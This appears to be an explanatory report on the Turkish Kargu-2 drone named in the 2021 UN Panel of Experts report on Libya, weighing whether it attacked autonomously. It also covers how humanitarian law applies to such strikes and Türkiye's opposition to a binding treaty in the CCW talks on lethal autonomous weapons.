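# Türkiye's position on lethal autonomous weapons and the Kargu-2 report from Libya

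## What the 2021 UN report said about the Kargu-2

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish attack drone with four rotors and an explosive charge that goes off at the target. One soldier can carry it. STM, a company affiliated with Türkiye's state defence industry agency, makes it. In March 2021, the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* said that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya's civil war. Many news outlets took this as the first known attack on people by a machine acting alone. STM denied that the drone can strike by itself, as Shephard Media reported in *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Experts disagree about what the panel meant.

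The passage on the Kargu-2 is two sentences long in a 548-page report. It matters beyond Libya because governments have argued for years over whether lethal autonomous weapons need a treaty, and Türkiye is among the states that oppose one.

### Autonomous weapons and the rules around them

A lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without further action by a person. States still dispute the exact wording of the definition. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case for law students, reprints an August 2021 statement in which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) described how these weapons work. After a person activates the weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target. The user does not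 choose the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike.

A loitering munition is a drone that carries a warhead, circles over an area and destroys itself when it strikes a target. With some models, an operator watches the video feed and picks the target. The Israeli Harpy, designed in the 1980s, can wait over an area for up to nine hours and dive on any air-defence radar whose signal it detects, without an operator picking the target. James Vincent explained in a June 2021 article for The Verge, which Rešlová also reprints, that people therefore disagree about whether the Harpy is a LAWS.

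International humanitarian law limits how wars are fought. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, do everything feasible to check that a target is military, and spare people who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, argued in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that these rules already forbid any weapon that cannot comply with them, and that commanders are responsible for the weapons they launch, whether or not anyone supervises those weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants new binding rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

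States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. These talks are separate from the work of the Security Council in New York, which runs the sanctions on Libya.

The discussion within the CCW takes place in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is open to every party to the convention.

The GGE decides by consensus, so one state can block a text that all the others want. A government that opposes a treaty, as Türkiye does, therefore has more influence in Geneva than it would have in a vote.

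### The battle for Tripoli and the arms embargo

On 4 April 2019, armed groups loyal to Khalifa Haftar, the commander who dominated eastern Libya, attacked Tripoli, the seat of the UN-recognised Government of National Accord. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya reported that the two sides had reached a stalemate on the ground by the end of that year. Haftar's forces held the roads into the capital and controlled the air over most of the country with jets, attack helicopters and armed drones. The government had Bayraktar TB2 armed drones from Türkiye, but Haftar's Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems, which the United Arab Emirates had given him, shot them down easily.

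Türkiye signed a military cooperation agreement with the government on 27 November 2019, and soon afterwards stationed frigates off the coast and set up anti-aircraft missiles at the airports of Tripoli and Misrata. As a result, Haftar lost his advantage in the air early in 2020. Turkish ships and aircraft could then bring in weapons without interference, and Turkish officers advised on how to use them. On 27 March 2020 the prime minister, Faiez Serraj, announced an offensive called Operation Peace Storm. His forces retook the western coast in April. Haftar's side lost the Al Watiyah air base on 18 May, according to Airwars's *Civilians return to shattered homes littered with IEDs and unexploded ordnance*, and by early June it had retreated from Tripoli altogether. The Kargu-2 passage concerns this retreat. Both armies were using loitering munitions by then, according to *Drone Losses Impact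 Turkey's Fighting in Libya*, Crino and Dreby's study of the April fighting.

These weapons were in Libya despite a UN arms embargo. Security Council resolution 1970 of 2011 obliges all member states to prevent the supply of arms to any side in the country. The panel called the embargo "totally ineffective" and listed violations by the United Arab Emirates, Russia and Jordan in support of Haftar, and many by Türkiye in support of the government.

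### The panel and its evidence

The Panel of Experts is a small group of independent investigators who report to the Security Council on breaches of the Libya sanctions. Six of them signed the 2021 report (S/2021/229), which covers 25 October 2019 to 24 January 2021. The panel gave it to the Council's sanctions committee on 18 February 2021, the committee considered it on 5 March, and the panel sent it to the president of the Security Council on 8 March. Headlines about killer robots became widespread only at the end of May.

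The report's annex on method required investigators to rely on verified documents, physical evidence and their own observation on site. Where they could not inspect something, they were to look for several independent sources. They could not use social media material as evidence without corroboration. For violations of international humanitarian law, the panel's stated standard of proof was "beyond a reasonable doubt". These standards were harder to meet in practice. The pandemic restricted travel, and the panel records a visit to Libya only in late November 2020, months after the fighting around Tripoli had ended. Türkiye, like Jordan and the Emirates, either did not answer the panel's questions about arms supplies or replied without detail.

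It is doubtful how much of this rigour applies to the Kargu-2 passage. The passage is in a six-paragraph part headed "Impact on conflict dynamics", which explains how illegal arms deliveries changed the course of the war. A footnote to the heading lists the sources for the whole part: confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, two published analyses by outside researchers, the panel's own continuing analysis, and commentary on social media. Paragraph 63, where the Kargu-2 appears, has two further footnotes, one supporting the announcement of Operation Peace Storm and the other a statement about electronic jamming. The two sentences about autonomous weapons have no footnote of their own but refer to an annex.

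The panel gave more detail about an attack that it did investigate, the air strike on the Tripoli military academy. It reported the date (4 January 2020) and the number of dead (30), discussed whether the cadets were lawful targets, and attached a Libyan military report that identified fragments of a Chinese-made guided missile.

### The drone as STM advertised it

STM had been selling the Kargu for some time before the battle. On 31 January 2020 the head of Türkiye's defence industry agency announced the first delivery of the newer Kargu-2 to Turkish forces, out of 356 on order. C4Defence reported in *Loitering Munition to Turkish Armed Forces* (2020) that the Kargu-2 had longer endurance, made less noise and was more autonomous than its predecessor. STM's product texts mostly use the name Kargu without a number, so it is not always clear which version a figure describes.

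Product text in sUAS News' *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2020) lists the drone's weight as about 7 kilograms, its width as 60 centimetres, its top speed as 72 kilometres an hour, its flight time as 30 minutes and its range as 5 kilometres. STM's *KARGU*, the current product page, gives a range of 6.5 kilometres with the standard ground antenna and 10 with an external one. The range is modest by all of these figures, so whoever launches a Kargu has to be fairly close to the front.

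The drone has a daylight camera with tenfold zoom and an infrared camera for night use. Unlike many loitering munitions, it can also break off an attack and return. STM (2021) put the warhead's weight at under 1.3 kilograms, while the defence publisher Janes cited a company figure of 1.4 kilograms and 840 metal fragments. Janes added that this directional anti-personnel charge was the only warhead available for years. An armour-piercing version came later, so a Kargu in Libya in 2020 would have carried a warhead meant mainly for use against people.

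As early as June 2018, STM advertised that the Kargu worked "in both autonomous and manual modes" and used onboard image processing and machine learning against targets such as a "vehicle, person etc." MilitaryLeak's *KARGU Autonomous Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2018) preserves the wording. The listed features included an "autonomous and precise hit", which suggests that the autonomy extended to the strike as well as the flight. In June 2020, as Haftar's forces were leaving the Tripoli area, STM's *AA Tours State of the Art Turkish UAV Maker* (2020) still called the product the "Autonomous Rotary Wing Attack Drone Kargu" and described exercises with swarms of up to 20. The 2018 wording was still in circulation in November 2020, after the Libyan ceasefire.

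None of these texts explains what the autonomous mode did. A drone can fly a route by itself, keep its camera on a target that a person has marked, or search for a target and attack it. Only the last would make it a LAWS. By July 2021, four months after the UN report, STM was saying that operators control every strike and that the drone uses autonomy only to navigate.

### Paragraph 63, phrase by phrase

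Paragraph 63 describes the government's offensive as a whole and is mostly about frigates, howitzers, rocket launchers and surveillance. Near the end, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya wrote that Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged". In military usage, to engage a target is to attack it, whether or not the attack succeeds. "Remotely" usually means that a crew steers an aircraft from a distance, though it could also describe launching a weapon and leaving it to search.

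The panel then attributed the attacks to unmanned combat aerial vehicles "or" LAWS. An unmanned combat aerial vehicle is an ordinary armed drone, such as the Bayraktar TB2, that fires missiles under the control of a distant crew. This wording does not show which weapons made which attacks, and read strictly, it would be true even if ordinary drones had made them all. But in the next paragraph the panel wrote that the retreating units suffered continual harassment from armed drones "and" lethal autonomous weapons systems, so it evidently believed that both were in use.

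The phrase "such as the STM Kargu-2" presents the drone as one example of a class, but the words that follow, "and other loitering munitions", make it unclear what the class is. They could mean that all the loitering munitions in Libya were autonomous weapons, or only that others were present. The panel did list one other in the government's arsenal, the Harpy, which it identified on 6 April 2020 without naming a supplier. The panel calls the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapons system in paragraph 63 but a "loitering munition" in the table of embargo violations and in the title of the annex, and its list of abbreviations spells out both terms without defining either.

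The second sentence made the news. In it, the panel wrote that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between operator and munition. Such weapons are useful where jammers cut radio links, as a Turkish-made system was doing to Haftar's drones at the time. But the panel was describing how the weapons were programmed, and a drone that can attack without a link may still have one that a soldier uses to pick the target.

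The panel summed up the capability as "fire, forget and find". A fire-and-forget missile steers itself to a target that a person chose before launch. Adding "find" means that the weapon searches for and chooses its target after launch. This is the closest the panel came to describing a LAWS in the full sense, though it again describes only what the weapon could do.

### The embargo finding and the gaps

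The panel was definite that the transfer of the Kargu-2 to the government's forces violated the embargo. Its table of violations gives 27 May 2020 as the date of identification and lists Türkiye as the state responsible. The table refers to annex 30, a single page titled "Infographic for STM Kargu-2 loitering munition". The annex belongs to a series of infographics in which the panel set out details and evidence of the main violations, so its purpose is to support the finding that the drone reached Libya in breach of the embargo. That finding did not depend on the drone's mode of operation, because the transfer of a Kargu-2 under full manual control would also have broken the embargo.

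The panel gave much less detail about the fighting, with no date or place for any Kargu-2 attack. Serraj announced the offensive on 27 March 2020 and the pursuit came afterwards, but news stories, including KPBS's *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own*, placed the event in March. The 27 May entry marks when the panel identified the transfer. An attack could have happened at any time during the weeks of the retreat, on one day or on many.

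The panel also did not report that a Kargu-2 killed or injured anyone. The report's next paragraph mentions "significant casualties", which Vincent applied to Haftar's troops in The Verge. But the panel was writing about the Pantsir air-defence systems, since the rest of the sentence describes how their crews tried to avoid jamming. The panel counted the dead from other attacks in its pages on violations of international humanitarian law, but did not mention the Kargu-2 there.

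The panel also offered no proof of which mode the Kargu-2s were in, such as flight data, intercepted signals or testimony from an operator. It described the signals intelligence in the campaign as Turkish-operated but did not say whether Libyan or Turkish soldiers launched the Kargu-2s, so it is unclear who would have decided to let them search for targets alone.

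## Whether a Kargu-2 chose and attacked targets by itself

New Scientist and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists drew wide attention to the panel's two sentences in late May 2021, and other outlets followed within days. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) first stated as fact that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers in Libya, then added "if confirmed" in the next sentence. The Independent expressed doubt in its headline, *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time*. Al-Monitor wrote of a possible debut for "killer robots" and noted that the panel had not said whether anyone died. Campaigners for a treaty were less cautious. Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* treated the use of autonomous weapons as established and called it the first noted in a UN report.

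### The case for an autonomous attack

Zachary Kallenborn, the researcher on drones and terrorism who wrote the Bulletin article, told The New York Times in *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) that the Kargu-2 was clearly used in the conflict, but that it was unclear whether its operators let it select a target and whether it harmed anyone while acting alone. In his reading, the panel "heavily implies, but does not state" that it did. In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021), he reduced the dispute to whether one operator had decided to use the autonomous mode against people. If the drone had such a mode, a single soldier would have needed to choose it only once during weeks of pursuit.

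The panel's text supports this reading. In two paragraphs, the panel used the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" three times, a term diplomats had been arguing over for years. It also wrote that these weapons harassed the retreating troops, which describes their use as well as their design. Its description matched what STM had been advertising since 2018, including the "autonomous and precise hit". Steve Trimble noted in *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* that STM's website described an autonomous mode in which algorithms identify the target.

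Trimble also wrote, mistakenly, that the UN Panel of Experts on Libya had attributed the claim about the Kargu-2 to a single confidential source. The footnote citing that source belongs to the panel's next sentence, on jamming, so it does not provide even thin evidence about the attack.

### What STM and the Turkish government answered

STM did not reply when The New York Times asked for comment. According to the EurAsian Times, STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia that a strike requires "a manual operator pressing a button" and that the operator can cancel it at any time before the drone attacks. He said STM used autonomy only for navigation and for telling humans, animals and vehicles apart. He added that the technology was advancing fast, "but we are not there yet", and that the company believed on ethical grounds that a person should take part in the decision.

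Olivier Dujardin, an analyst at the French intelligence research centre CF2R, used STM's videos and sales documents to infer how a Kargu-2 strike would work. His Theatrum Belli article, *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, describes an operator who flies the drone from a tablet. The software appears to recognise certain things, such as people and vehicles. The operator manually selects one, and the drone follows it. On a further order, the drone carries out the attack unaided, but the radio link stays open so the operator can call it off or make the drone destroy itself. The automation allows someone who isn't a trained pilot to operate the drone, and lets it finish its dive if a jammer cuts the link in the last seconds. Dujardin saw no real difference between this and a fire-and-forget missile.

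His account is the best support for the denial because it explains how STM could honestly advertise an autonomous hit without selling a weapon that picks its own targets.

İsmail Demir, then head of the government's defence industry agency, also denied that the drone had attacked autonomously, but he conceded more than Güleryüz had. "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field," he said in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. He argued that procedure ruled out such an attack, because the Turkish Armed Forces have a clear mechanism for issuing the final order and never engage a target that they cannot determine with complete certainty. In a second article, TurDef complained of a Western media campaign against STM and similarly wrote that the decision about the target belongs to the ground control unit, which a person operates.

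STM and the government both had reasons to deny the story, though that does not make their denials false. STM hoped to export the drone, and the drone's presence in Libya had already put Türkiye in breach of the embargo. The larger weakness is that both men described how operators are supposed to use a Kargu, and neither produced a record of any flight in Libya. Demir's assurance also concerned Turkish forces, but the panel had not established whether Turkish or Libyan soldiers launched the drones.

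### The analysts who left the question open

Several specialists thought that the press had made too much of an unclear passage. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations told The New York Times that the panel had not explained how independently the drone acted, how much human oversight it had, or how it affected the fighting. In an article that Rešlová reprints, Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 was "open to being used in an autonomous way" but said that "we don't necessarily know if it was."

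McDonald also noted that howitzers and long-range missiles were in use in the same fighting, so it would be hard to attribute any casualty to one weapon. This matters because later accounts went beyond the panel's report, which gave no casualties or date for any Kargu-2 attack. Axios read the report as implying deaths. George Mason University reported in a news item that the drone contributed to the casualties, and even Dujardin, who disbelieved the whole scenario, wrote that the UN had affirmed a killing on 27 March 2020.

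Franke's second objection would apply even if the drone had acted alone. Armies had used loitering munitions in several earlier conflicts, and manufacturers had long claimed that some of them could act autonomously. If a Harpy diving on a radar counts as an autonomous attack, the first such attack probably happened well before 2020. Vincent pointed out in the same reprinted article that a loose enough definition would include land mines.

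Kallenborn replied that the kind of target makes the difference. A Harpy looks for radar signals, which a child walking down the street does not emit. A drone that classifies camera images might mistake the child for a soldier, or a farmer's rake for a gun. This is a good reason to treat the Kargu-2 as something new if it selected people by their appearance, but it is not evidence that the drone did so.

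*Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, an analysis published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, answers the question of whether the Kargu-2 had crossed the threshold with "It's impossible to say." According to the analysis, the drones probably had some ability to pick out moving objects, and perhaps to tell people from cars. They probably could not rank objectives, adapt their tactics or apply the law of war, and so were "not quite killer robots". That standard is demanding, because a LAWS needs only to select and attack targets by itself, which quite crude software could do badly.

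### Three ways to attack a convoy

A made-up case makes the disagreement easier to follow. Three army lorries are retreating along a road, and a soldier with a Kargu-2 is four kilometres behind them.

The soldier could watch the video feed and steer the drone into the leading lorry. This attack would fail if a jammer cut the radio link before impact.

The soldier could instead fly the drone over the convoy, mark the leading lorry on the tablet and order the attack. If the link then failed five seconds before impact, the drone would still hit the lorry because the software had already locked on to its image.

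Or the soldier could enter a stretch of road and the class "vehicle" before launch. The drone flies there with its radio off, searches, and dives on the first object its software classes as a vehicle. The soldier does not know which object the drone will hit, or whether it will be an army lorry.

| Mode | Radio link needed | Fits "without requiring data connectivity" | Who selects the target |
|---|---|---|---|
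| Operator steers to impact | Until impact | No | The operator |
| Operator marks a target, drone homes in | Until the operator has marked the target and ordered the attack | Yes, for the final dive | The operator |
| Operator sets an area and a class of target | None after launch | Yes | The drone |

So the panel's phrase excludes only the first mode. Both of the others fit it, and only the last is a LAWS.

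The words "programmed" and "find" fit the last mode better. A strict reader could add that an operator who marks a lorry during the flight needs a data connection for part of the attack. But people at the time also read the words as describing homing. The KPBS story explained "fire, forget and find" as a weapon that guides itself to its target once fired. The UN's French translators, whose version Dujardin quoted, wrote "autoguidage automatique" (automatic homing) and left out the finding. The English text deserves more weight because it is the original, but the panel uses terms loosely elsewhere, so it is risky to rely heavily on one verb.

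Dujardin doubted that anyone would want to fly the drone without a link, but the retreat suggests a reason to do so. By his figures, a Kargu-2 must stay within five kilometres of its operator to keep its radio link, but at its advertised top speed it could, in theory, fly 36 kilometres in half an hour. Troops fleeing by road would soon be out of radio range, and a pursuer might well have wanted a weapon that could follow them.

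He also argued that the technology did not yet allow such attacks, because it could recognise only objects such as vehicles and humans, and a small drone lacks the computing power to recognise faces in a complicated scene. This is a fair objection to the idea of a Kargu-2 hunting a particular person. It is much weaker against the third mode, which needs only the broad classes that Güleryüz said the drone could tell apart. The third mode differs from the second in that the software allows the drone to act on its own classification without waiting for an operator's mark, and no one has published the 2020 software.

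### What the panel could have known

The second and third modes look the same from the ground. "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually," Kallenborn told The Verge. An eyewitness could report that a small drone dived on a lorry, but not whether a person or the drone had selected it.

Dujardin pressed this point hardest. He argued that someone nearby would have needed equipment for intercepting radio signals and prior knowledge of the frequencies to establish that the drones had no data link. He thought it very unlikely that the panel's witnesses had either, and concluded that the panel had probably extrapolated from STM's documentation at a time of intense public interest in killer robots. He also suggested, without offering evidence, that the panel might have deliberately slanted its account to press governments into regulating military AI.

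The theory that the panel inferred the drone's operating mode from the brochure is plausible, because the passage refers readers only to a product infographic and its language is close to STM's advertising. But the panel also listed confidential military sources for this part of its report, and one of them could have been an officer who knew how the crews set up their drones. Dujardin assumed that the panel's sources were bystanders at best, but he had no special access to its files. The UN declined to comment to The New York Times.

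The published evidence supports the analysts who left the question open. The panel's report is good evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, but weak evidence of which mode its operators used. STM's denial does not settle the question, because the company advertised autonomy before the report and disclaimed it afterwards. UNIDIR wrote more generally that contractors' claims of artificial intelligence are often about as credible as a malign actor's assurances that a person is always in control.

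### What the law would ask of such an attack

Hitoshi Nasu, writing for the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, thought the debate over a first killing by a machine was misguided. He saw the humanitarian questions as whether the drones could operate within the law, whether the soldiers used them lawfully in the circumstances, and who was accountable. The panel did not say that anyone had used a Kargu-2 unlawfully, so his analysis concerns what the law would require of such a strike.

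Retreating fighters and an army's supply lorries are still lawful targets, but telling them from everyone else is difficult. Nasu thought that software trained on uniforms and other military markings might help with this, but in a civil war many fighters wear ordinary clothes, and some civilians carry rifles to defend their land. The classes Güleryüz named (humans, animals and vehicles) do not correspond to any legal category, and a drone can recognise a vehicle without distinguishing an army lorry from a family's car.

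Nasu proposed confining the drone to an area where commanders expect no civilians. If they also take all feasible precautions to make sure that none are there, they can meet most of their duties even with the drone out of contact. The small explosive charge helps, and he considered weighing civilian harm against military gain a minor issue outside populated areas. A desert road might qualify, but the roads out of a capital city would be harder to clear of civilians, with people fleeing the same battle.

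Restricting the area does not protect wounded or surrendering fighters, which Nasu considered the most relevant problem for Libya. A camera may not reveal that a man lying by the road is unconscious or has internal injuries. Software could perhaps detect that a fighter has thrown away a weapon, but some people who want to surrender are unable to do so. Attackers must also call off a strike once it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful. An operator with a working link can do this, but with the link off, compliance depends on whether the drone can recognise the situation and break off by itself. Nasu argued that a commander who used the drone knowing that it could not spare such people might be giving an order of no quarter, the war crime of refusing to let the enemy surrender.

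Nasu did not conclude that a person must approve each strike. Artillery crews have long fired on people they cannot see, and he asked why a drone that attacks selectively should be considered less humane than an artillery barrage. Commanders are responsible for both kinds of attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross disagrees when the targets are people, because it objects to software making that decision at all. By Nasu's reasoning, the third mode would have been lawful on some Libyan roads and unlawful on others.

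### Later claims and missing evidence

STM has since begun advertising the Kargu as autonomous again, and it now claims much more than it did in 2018. In a video that STM (2025) presented at an arms fair in Istanbul, six Kargus fly in formation and detect a mock enemy vehicle and a group of personnel. The swarm then divides without instruction. Three drones with anti-personnel warheads dive at the personnel, and three with armour-piercing warheads dive at the vehicle.

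On 20 May 2026, at a Turkish military exercise near İzmir, 20 Kargus took off under one operator's control and attacked targets with live warheads. Güleryüz, who had said in 2021 that "we are not there yet", praised the "fully autonomous destruction of targets". According to STM (2026), each drone can make mission decisions independently, and the swarm detects, classifies and ranks targets and divides them among its drones. The company did not say whether the operator had to approve the strikes or could stop them, but STM's description fits the third mode far better than the push-button procedure of 2021.

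This makes the ethical part of the 2021 denial hard to rely on as a description of company policy. It does not show what the drones could do in Libya in 2020. STM dates the swarm's field tests to January 2026, and the software may have little in common with the 2020 version.

Bode and Watts (2023), two scholars of international security, wrote that loitering munitions with automated, autonomous and AI technologies in their targeting functions had also been used in Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria and Ukraine. As in Libya, the use of these munitions does not establish whether a person or the weapon chose the targets.

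Several kinds of evidence could still settle different parts of the Libyan case. Mission logs from the drone or its ground control unit would be the best evidence if they recorded the operator's last command and when the software fixed on a target. An unexploded Kargu-2 from 2020 could show whether the third mode existed, which would test Güleryüz's denial, but not whether a soldier had used it. UNIDIR warned that even taking a weapon apart does not always reveal what it can do. Recordings of radio traffic would be less useful, because the link could be silent in the last seconds whether the drone was homing in on a target the operator had chosen or had selected one itself. An operator could say which mode the crew used, but a soldier who had sent a drone to find and attack people without supervision would have reason to keep quiet.

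The panel's own notes would at least show whether anyone told the investigators how the drones were set, or whether they took it from STM's brochure. The panel was still at work in late 2024, when it sent the Security Council another final report, *Letter dated 6 December 2024 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2024). The Council was therefore able to ask the panel, although the promise of confidentiality to military sources might have prevented a full reply.

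## Türkiye's case against a treaty in the Geneva talks, and the replies to it

The dispute over Libya centered on what one drone's software could do and who chose its targets. Diplomats in Geneva have spent more than a decade trying to write general rules on both points. Türkiye wants these talks to stay in the CCW and accepts general principles, but it opposes a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that creates obligations for the states that join it.

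### From 2021 to the 2024 working paper

Turkish delegates spoke several times in Geneva in 2021, the year of the panel's report, according to speaker lists kept by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation. *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) lists Türkiye as a speaker on 4 August, when the group discussed how to characterise autonomous weapons and what part people should play in using them. Türkiye spoke again in late September, on 1 October and on 2 December. *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference* adds a Turkish speech on 13 December, at the meeting the convention's parties hold every five years to review it. The lists name the speakers but don't include their arguments, so they do not show whether Türkiye or anyone else raised the Libya report on 2 December.

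Türkiye stated its view in writing in November 2024, when it submitted the one-page *Working Paper* (Republic of Türkiye, 2024) to the annual meeting of the CCW's parties. One of the paper's seven paragraphs deals with autonomous weapons. "CCW is the right forum to address challenges posed by LAWS," Türkiye wrote, adding that it promoted transparency and accountability in military AI and had hosted a regional workshop on the subject in Istanbul that May. Türkiye took no position on a treaty in the paper.

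A state can prefer Geneva as the forum without opposing a treaty. In September 2026 Russia, the United States, India and Israel praised the CCW as the place for these talks, but so did Brazil, Norway and South Africa, which want the talks to become negotiations. The two camps disagree about what kind of text the CCW should produce.

Two other paragraphs of the working paper are not easy to reconcile with Türkiye's later position. Türkiye complained that arms exports to Israel contradicted a political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas. It also asked the parties to examine the exploding pagers in Lebanon and Syria under Amended Protocol II, the CCW's binding rules on mines and booby traps. Because the declaration, unlike the protocol, is not legally binding, Türkiye could cite it to accuse the exporters of breaking a promise but not of breaking the law. In a September 2026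 speech, the Palestinian delegation made a similar complaint about the declaration and called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

### What Türkiye put on record in September 2026

In 2023 the CCW's parties told the GGE to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a draft called the rolling text. When he opened the last session on 31 August 2026, he warned delegates that they had the room for only 30 more hours, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

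Türkiye gave its main statement on 4 September, while delegates were still finishing the text, although it had meant to speak after the adoption. In den Bosch then stopped the clock, so that when the GGE adopted its report early on Saturday morning, it was officially still Friday. The wording of the Turkish statement comes from an automatic transcript that the United Nations published but does not treat as an official record. The transcript's phrase "a legally binding instrument or laws" should almost certainly end in "on LAWS", since the acronym appears as "laws" throughout.

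Türkiye congratulated the chair, called the set of elements a significant achievement and said that it was ready to join the consensus. But it said that the elements created no new legal obligations and did not settle the form of any future instrument. It added that the GGE's work should "neither serve as a step towards nor constitute the basis for" a binding instrument, and that any document should remain a framework that sets out the areas where states already agree.

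The rest of the statement dealt with particular paragraphs. Türkiye asked for the full statement to appear in the record and in writing on the convention's website, and In den Bosch agreed. Such statements matter later, when governments argue about what they accepted, and this one shows which readings of the text worried Türkiye.

### Paragraph 25 and the Kargu-2

Paragraph 25 of the set of elements describes the weapons covered by the other paragraphs. In a December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS (2025) provisionally agreed to describe them as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. Under the draft, an operator setting the target's parameters does not by itself exclude a weapon from the description.

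By the last day the governing words were "is capable of", and shortly before Türkiye spoke, In den Bosch explained how he understood them. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," he said, according to the United Nations transcript. He said that neither the purpose of a weapon's design nor its primary function was decisive. The GGE had considered proposals based on those criteria and had not adopted them.

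He also explained that a "specific group of targets" means targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a category, and the weapon works out which objects in that category to attack, paragraph 25 still covers it.

This reading classifies a weapon by its capability. The Kargu-2, as the UN panel described it, could find its target without further control after a soldier fired it, so on this reading it is a LAWS even if the crews in Libya picked every target by hand. Analysts disagreed in 2021 about which mode the crews had used. That would still matter for judging the attacks, but not for classifying the drone.

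STM said in 2021 that the software could only follow and strike an object that an operator had marked. If so, the drone could not select a target and falls outside paragraph 25. İsmail Demir's remark that Türkiye had the technology to field an autonomous version does not change this, because he was describing what the industry could do, not the software in a particular drone.

The swarm that STM demonstrated in 2026 is harder to classify. If a soldier points it at three particular lorries and lets the drones decide which one hits which lorry, the soldier has arguably determined a specific group of targets. A soldier who orders the same swarm to attack any vehicles on a stretch of road has specified only a category. If the software can carry out the second order, In den Bosch's emphasis on capability would make the swarm a LAWS on both missions. STM says the drones detect, classify and rank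 targets, which suggests that the software can, but the company has not described the orders an operator gives.

Türkiye began its statement by saying it would not discuss paragraph 25, and a few minutes later said it regarded the characterisation as descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings. It did not contest the chair's explanation. Colombia and Ireland have since treated that explanation as part of the outcome, which could make it harder for a state to argue later that a drone with a manual mode is not a LAWS. Classifying a weapon as a LAWS does not make it illegal, however. The GGE combined prohibitions on some weapons and uses with rules for the rest, and none of these are binding yet.

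### The "must" clauses and Additional Protocol I

Several paragraphs of the set of elements list things that states "must" do. Türkiye accepts these as restatements of existing duties, which apply to each state only to the extent of its own obligations. It mentioned Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, which it has not joined. Article 36 of that treaty requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. Türkiye said each state should carry out the legal reviews in paragraph 37 according to its own obligations.

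Türkiye also declined to acknowledge that the clauses reflect settled customary law, the rules that bind states through general practice whether or not they have signed a treaty. Without this reservation, another government could cite Türkiye's agreement as evidence that Türkiye accepts a duty to review weapons.

In a March 2026 statement to the GGE, Stop Killer Robots (2026) said that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires weapons reviews, and asked for the section on such measures to become the basis of legal rules. But Article 36 binds only parties to the protocol, and Türkiye is not one, so this point does not rebut its case.

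Treaty supporters can nevertheless use Türkiye's argument. If one army has a treaty duty to review an autonomous drone and its neighbour does not, existing law is uneven, and states usually fix that with a new protocol. New Zealand said at the preparatory meeting on 8 September that a binding instrument would establish "common obligations and standards", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". A protocol would still bind only the states that joined it, and Türkiye might not join.

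Singapore argued against haste, saying that many would consider a binding instrument the gold standard, but that a premature one would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed out. Norway replied, in effect, that states settle such differences by negotiating. It pointed to the CCW's talks on explosive remnants of war in the early 2000s, when the negotiating mandate provided for meetings of technical experts alongside the negotiations. Austria argued that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not resolve anything the GGE had left open.

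Singapore's objection is a good one, but it is about timing. It is a reason to work on bringing in the main producers, and a negotiation might do that. Türkiye goes further and does not want the work to lead to a treaty at all. On that point it is closer to Russia, which told the same meeting that existing law fully applies and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

The Red Cross delegate opposed more discussion, saying that the GGE's mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done" and that the only sensible next step was to create the instrument that the elements were meant for.

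### Human control and mission parameters

Türkiye said that the references to "control" and "human judgment" set no standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It added that paragraph 36(d) allows autonomous functions, including for self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand.

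Most supporters of a treaty do not ask for constant direct control, and hardly anyone would object to a drone steering itself around a hill. Italy praised the adopted text and described it as recognising human control exercised "directly or indirectly", which is compatible with the Turkish reading.

Türkiye offered navigation and self-protection as examples, but a commander can also authorise a stretch of road and the class "vehicle" as parameters before launch. If the Turkish reading extends to target selection, it would permit an attack in which the drone picks the victim. Türkiye did not say it intended this, but the wording is broad enough to allow it.

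The Red Cross would restrict the targets of autonomous weapons rather than require someone to supervise the whole flight. In its working paper for the last GGE session, summarised in ICRC (2026), it recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons that are designed or used to target people directly. It would limit the others to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, but not civilian cars that fighters are using. Under such a rule, soldiers could not send a Kargu with an anti-personnel warhead to search for people on its own. They could still use it against people whom an operator had selected, and they could let a Kargu search for tanks.

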